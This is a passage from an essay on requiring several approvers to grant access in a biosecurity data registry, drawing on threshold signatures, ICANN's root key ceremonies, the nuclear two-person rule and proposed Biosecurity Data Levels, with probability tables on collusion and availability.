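With FROST, whether the whole key was ever in one place depends on how the registry creates it. One trusted machine can create the key and deal out the pieces, but that machine will have held the whole key. The approvers can instead create the pieces together, so that no machine ever holds the whole key, but this takes more work. One approver can also spoil a signing attempt by refusing to take part or sending a bad number. The coordinator can identify whoever sent a bad number and try again with somebody else.

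With a three-of-five rule, an attacker who controls the coordinator and two approvers can't forge a signature. But the attacker could send the honest approvers a false credential, and their computers would sign it if they were set to sign automatically. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate what they receive. For a registry, each approver's own device should display the applicant's name and level of access, and sign only after the approver agrees.

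### How safe is three of five?

Suppose each approver has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Writing p for that chance, the probability that at least three of five are corrupt is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which comes to about 0.12 percent. Now suppose each approver is unavailable 10 percent of the time. The same formula with p = 0.9 gives the chance that at least three can be reached, which is 99.1 percent.

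| Rule | Enough corrupt approvers to issue a credential | Enough available approvers |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 90% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 81% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring approval from any three of five approvers is safer and more reliable than relying on a single approver. Requiring all five would protect even better against forgery, but any one approver could then block every application.

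These figures depend on the approvers being independent. Suppose instead that they share an employer, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is corrupt and can make all five sign. Even if each approver's total risk stays at 5 percent, the chance that at least three are corrupt rises to about 1.1 percent, nine times as high. Sharing an honest employer is also a risk, because one strike or network failure could make all five unavailable.

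A government has similar power if all five approvers live in its country. It can order them to approve an agent or to refuse every applicant from a rival country. Controlling three approvers would be enough for either, because approval takes three votes and the other two couldn't approve anyone on their own. A registry could therefore limit each country and employer to two approvers, so that no single government could control the result, though two acting together still could.

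### Root keys, missiles and websites

The best-documented working example of requiring several approvers protects the internet's root name servers, where the search for any website's address begins. Software around the world relies on one key to verify the root's records. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses that key at regular ceremonies, each of which normally covers the next three months.

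IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Recovering certain master key material takes five of seven other key holders, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The hardware contains the whole key, so this is not a threshold signature, but a corrupt ICANN employee can't use it alone. ICANN also streams the ceremonies live to the public.

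Both of the best-known disruptions happened in 2020. On February 11, the day before a ceremony, staff found they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) says the fault did not endanger the key, and *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) notes that ICANN also had a complete replica facility in Virginia. By February 15 workers had opened the safe and were installing a new lock. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) set the ceremony for that midnight, so one faulty safe had delayed it by about three days even though there were seven officers.

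The pandemic weakened the rule, because ICANN's staff held keys that outsiders were supposed to control. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reported that four of the outside representatives sent staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes so that staff could act as their surrogates at the April ceremony. The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony would cover nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place. The longer period made it less likely that ICANN would soon have to use surrogates again.

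Under the US military's two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two trained people must be present, each able to recognize if the other does something wrong, and launching a missile takes more than one officer. The rule protects against a lone saboteur, but the president can still order a launch alone, and the officers who carry it out check only that the order is authentic.

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realized. Several people should have checked the missiles. The special protections for nuclear weapons weren't applied because everyone thought the warheads were somewhere else. A registry that required several approvers only for its highest tier could fail in the same way if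 someone put a dangerous application in a lower tier.

Certificate authorities recently adopted a version of multiple approval that relies on computers instead of people. To confirm that an applicant controls a website, an authority may ask the applicant to post a code there and then check for it. An attacker who diverts the authority's internet traffic can supply the code from his own server. In February 2022, thieves used a false certificate obtained this way to steal about $1.9 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency service. Since 2025, industry rules have required authorities to check from several places on the internet and refuse a certificate if too few of the checks match.

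A diversion that affects only part of the internet now usually fails, because the other locations still reach the real site. But if the attacker has broken into the website itself, every location receives the same false code.

### Five honest people with one file

Requiring several approvers to sign stops a thief who steals one approver's piece of the key, or a lone insider who takes a bribe. It does not stop an impostor if the approvers all read the same application and are convinced by a forged letter in it.

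A vote can even make this worse, because it amplifies whatever most approvers would think anyway. Suppose each of the five approvers has a 20 percent chance of believing a clumsy forgery. At least three will believe it only about 6 percent of the time. But if a better forgery has an 80 percent chance of convincing each approver, at least three will believe it about 94 percent of the time.

The same applies to honest applicants. If each approver has only a 30 percent chance of accepting Teresa Quispe's little-known institute, at least three of five will accept it about 16 percent of the time. She would have a better chance with one reviewer, and a better chance still if that reviewer phoned the institute in Arequipa.

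To avoid sharing the same mistakes, three approvers could each use separate evidence to answer a different one of vetting's three questions, about the person, the project and the tool. All three answers would have to be yes, and one approver could no longer stand in for another. With one person for each question and the same 10 percent absence rate, approval would be possible only 73 percent of the time. With two qualified people for each question, either of whom could answer it, approval would be possible 97 percent of the time.

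This arrangement is weaker against bribery when a real scientist proposes a dangerous project, because the scientist would pass the identity check honestly and might need to corrupt only the reviewer who judges the project. For the few most dangerous requests, both project reviewers should have to agree, even if that sometimes means waiting for one to return from leave.

### Which access is worth the wait

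Several approvers take more time than one, so a registry needs a way to decide when to require them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible starting point by sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data in training.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed control |
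|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most biology | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Identity accreditation |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the specific use |
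| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes the proposal as a complement to NTI's risk levels, which govern who may use the finished tools. Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose requiring several approvers at any level. BDL-4 seems the clearest candidate, because it covers the worst possible misuse and probably very few researchers would need it. If 2 percent of 9,000 applicants needed it, and three approvers each spent two hours on every application, reviews would take 1,080 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Applying the same rule to all 9,000 would take about 35 full-time staff.

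The case for several approvers is weaker for BDL-3, where Quispe's experimental data on hantaviruses would probably belong. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to use such data inside a secure computing environment, where they bring their software to the data and can take out only results that pass a check. A mistaken approval there is partly reversible because the operator can end access while the data remain in the environment, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded file. A registry could let one reviewer approve work inside the environment and require three approvers before anything sensitive leaves it.

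The levels may not match how dangerous the data is. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns more about dangerous traits from experimental results, such as how a mutation affects a virus's spread, than from genetic sequences alone. But some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences, and they acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences. Some BDL-1 data would then need much stricter controls. Yassif, in an article for NTI, also considers it an open question how much biological data such controls need to cover.

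The Minot problem could recur when someone assigns the level. Under the proposal, the lead researcher classifies the data before collecting them, and a committee reviews the decision. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and handle some of the more worrying experiments itself. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to be objective enough to leave little room for local judgment, which should make it harder to get a BDL-4 dataset classified as BDL-2.

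They also want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. A registry could ask all five approvers at once and act once three agree. If the five approve after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 days, the researcher waits four days instead of 12.

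### Approvals during an outbreak

Four days could be too long when a new virus is spreading. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, objects that this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus openly on January 10, 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. In January, an expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift restrictions before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and the panel might not yet have met.

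The obvious shortcut is to require fewer approvals in an emergency. Suppose an epidemic leaves each approver available only half the time. The table compares that shortcut with adding four reserve approvers:

| Rule | Enough corrupt approvers | Approval possible in normal times | Approval possible in the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99.1% | 50% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 99.95% | 81% |
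| Three of nine | 0.84% | Over 99.99% | 91% |

Adding reserve approvers is safer and more reliable than lowering the approval threshold. Shamir's method makes this practical because a group can create extra pieces of a key without changing the existing ones. The registry would have to recruit and vet the reserves before the outbreak, and keep to its limit on how many approvers come from one country or employer.

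The registry could also do much of the approving in advance, as ICANN did when it signed nine months ahead. Public-health laboratories and vaccine developers could pass the full check in a quiet year and receive credentials that cover any newly discovered virus. They would then get access without another vote once an agreed trigger occurred, such as a health authority's report that an unknown virus is spreading between people. But openly shared data also reach scientists whom no list would have included. For an ordinary genome sequence early in an outbreak, that benefit probably outweighs the risk. That is less clear for experiments on what would make the virus spread faster, so access to those could still require three approvers while everything else was open.

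For an applicant who is not on the list, one approver could grant access for 72 hours inside the secure environment, with nothing allowed out, while the others examine the file. If three approvers had not agreed by the deadline, the access would end automatically. An impostor would have reason to claim an emergency, so the approvers should confirm the outbreak with a health authority. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate instructions for unavailable officers, unavailable buildings, a compromised key and a lost one. A registry would need to write and rehearse something similar before its first outbreak. Otherwise, its staff would probably stand in for the missing outsiders, as ICANN's staff did in 2020.
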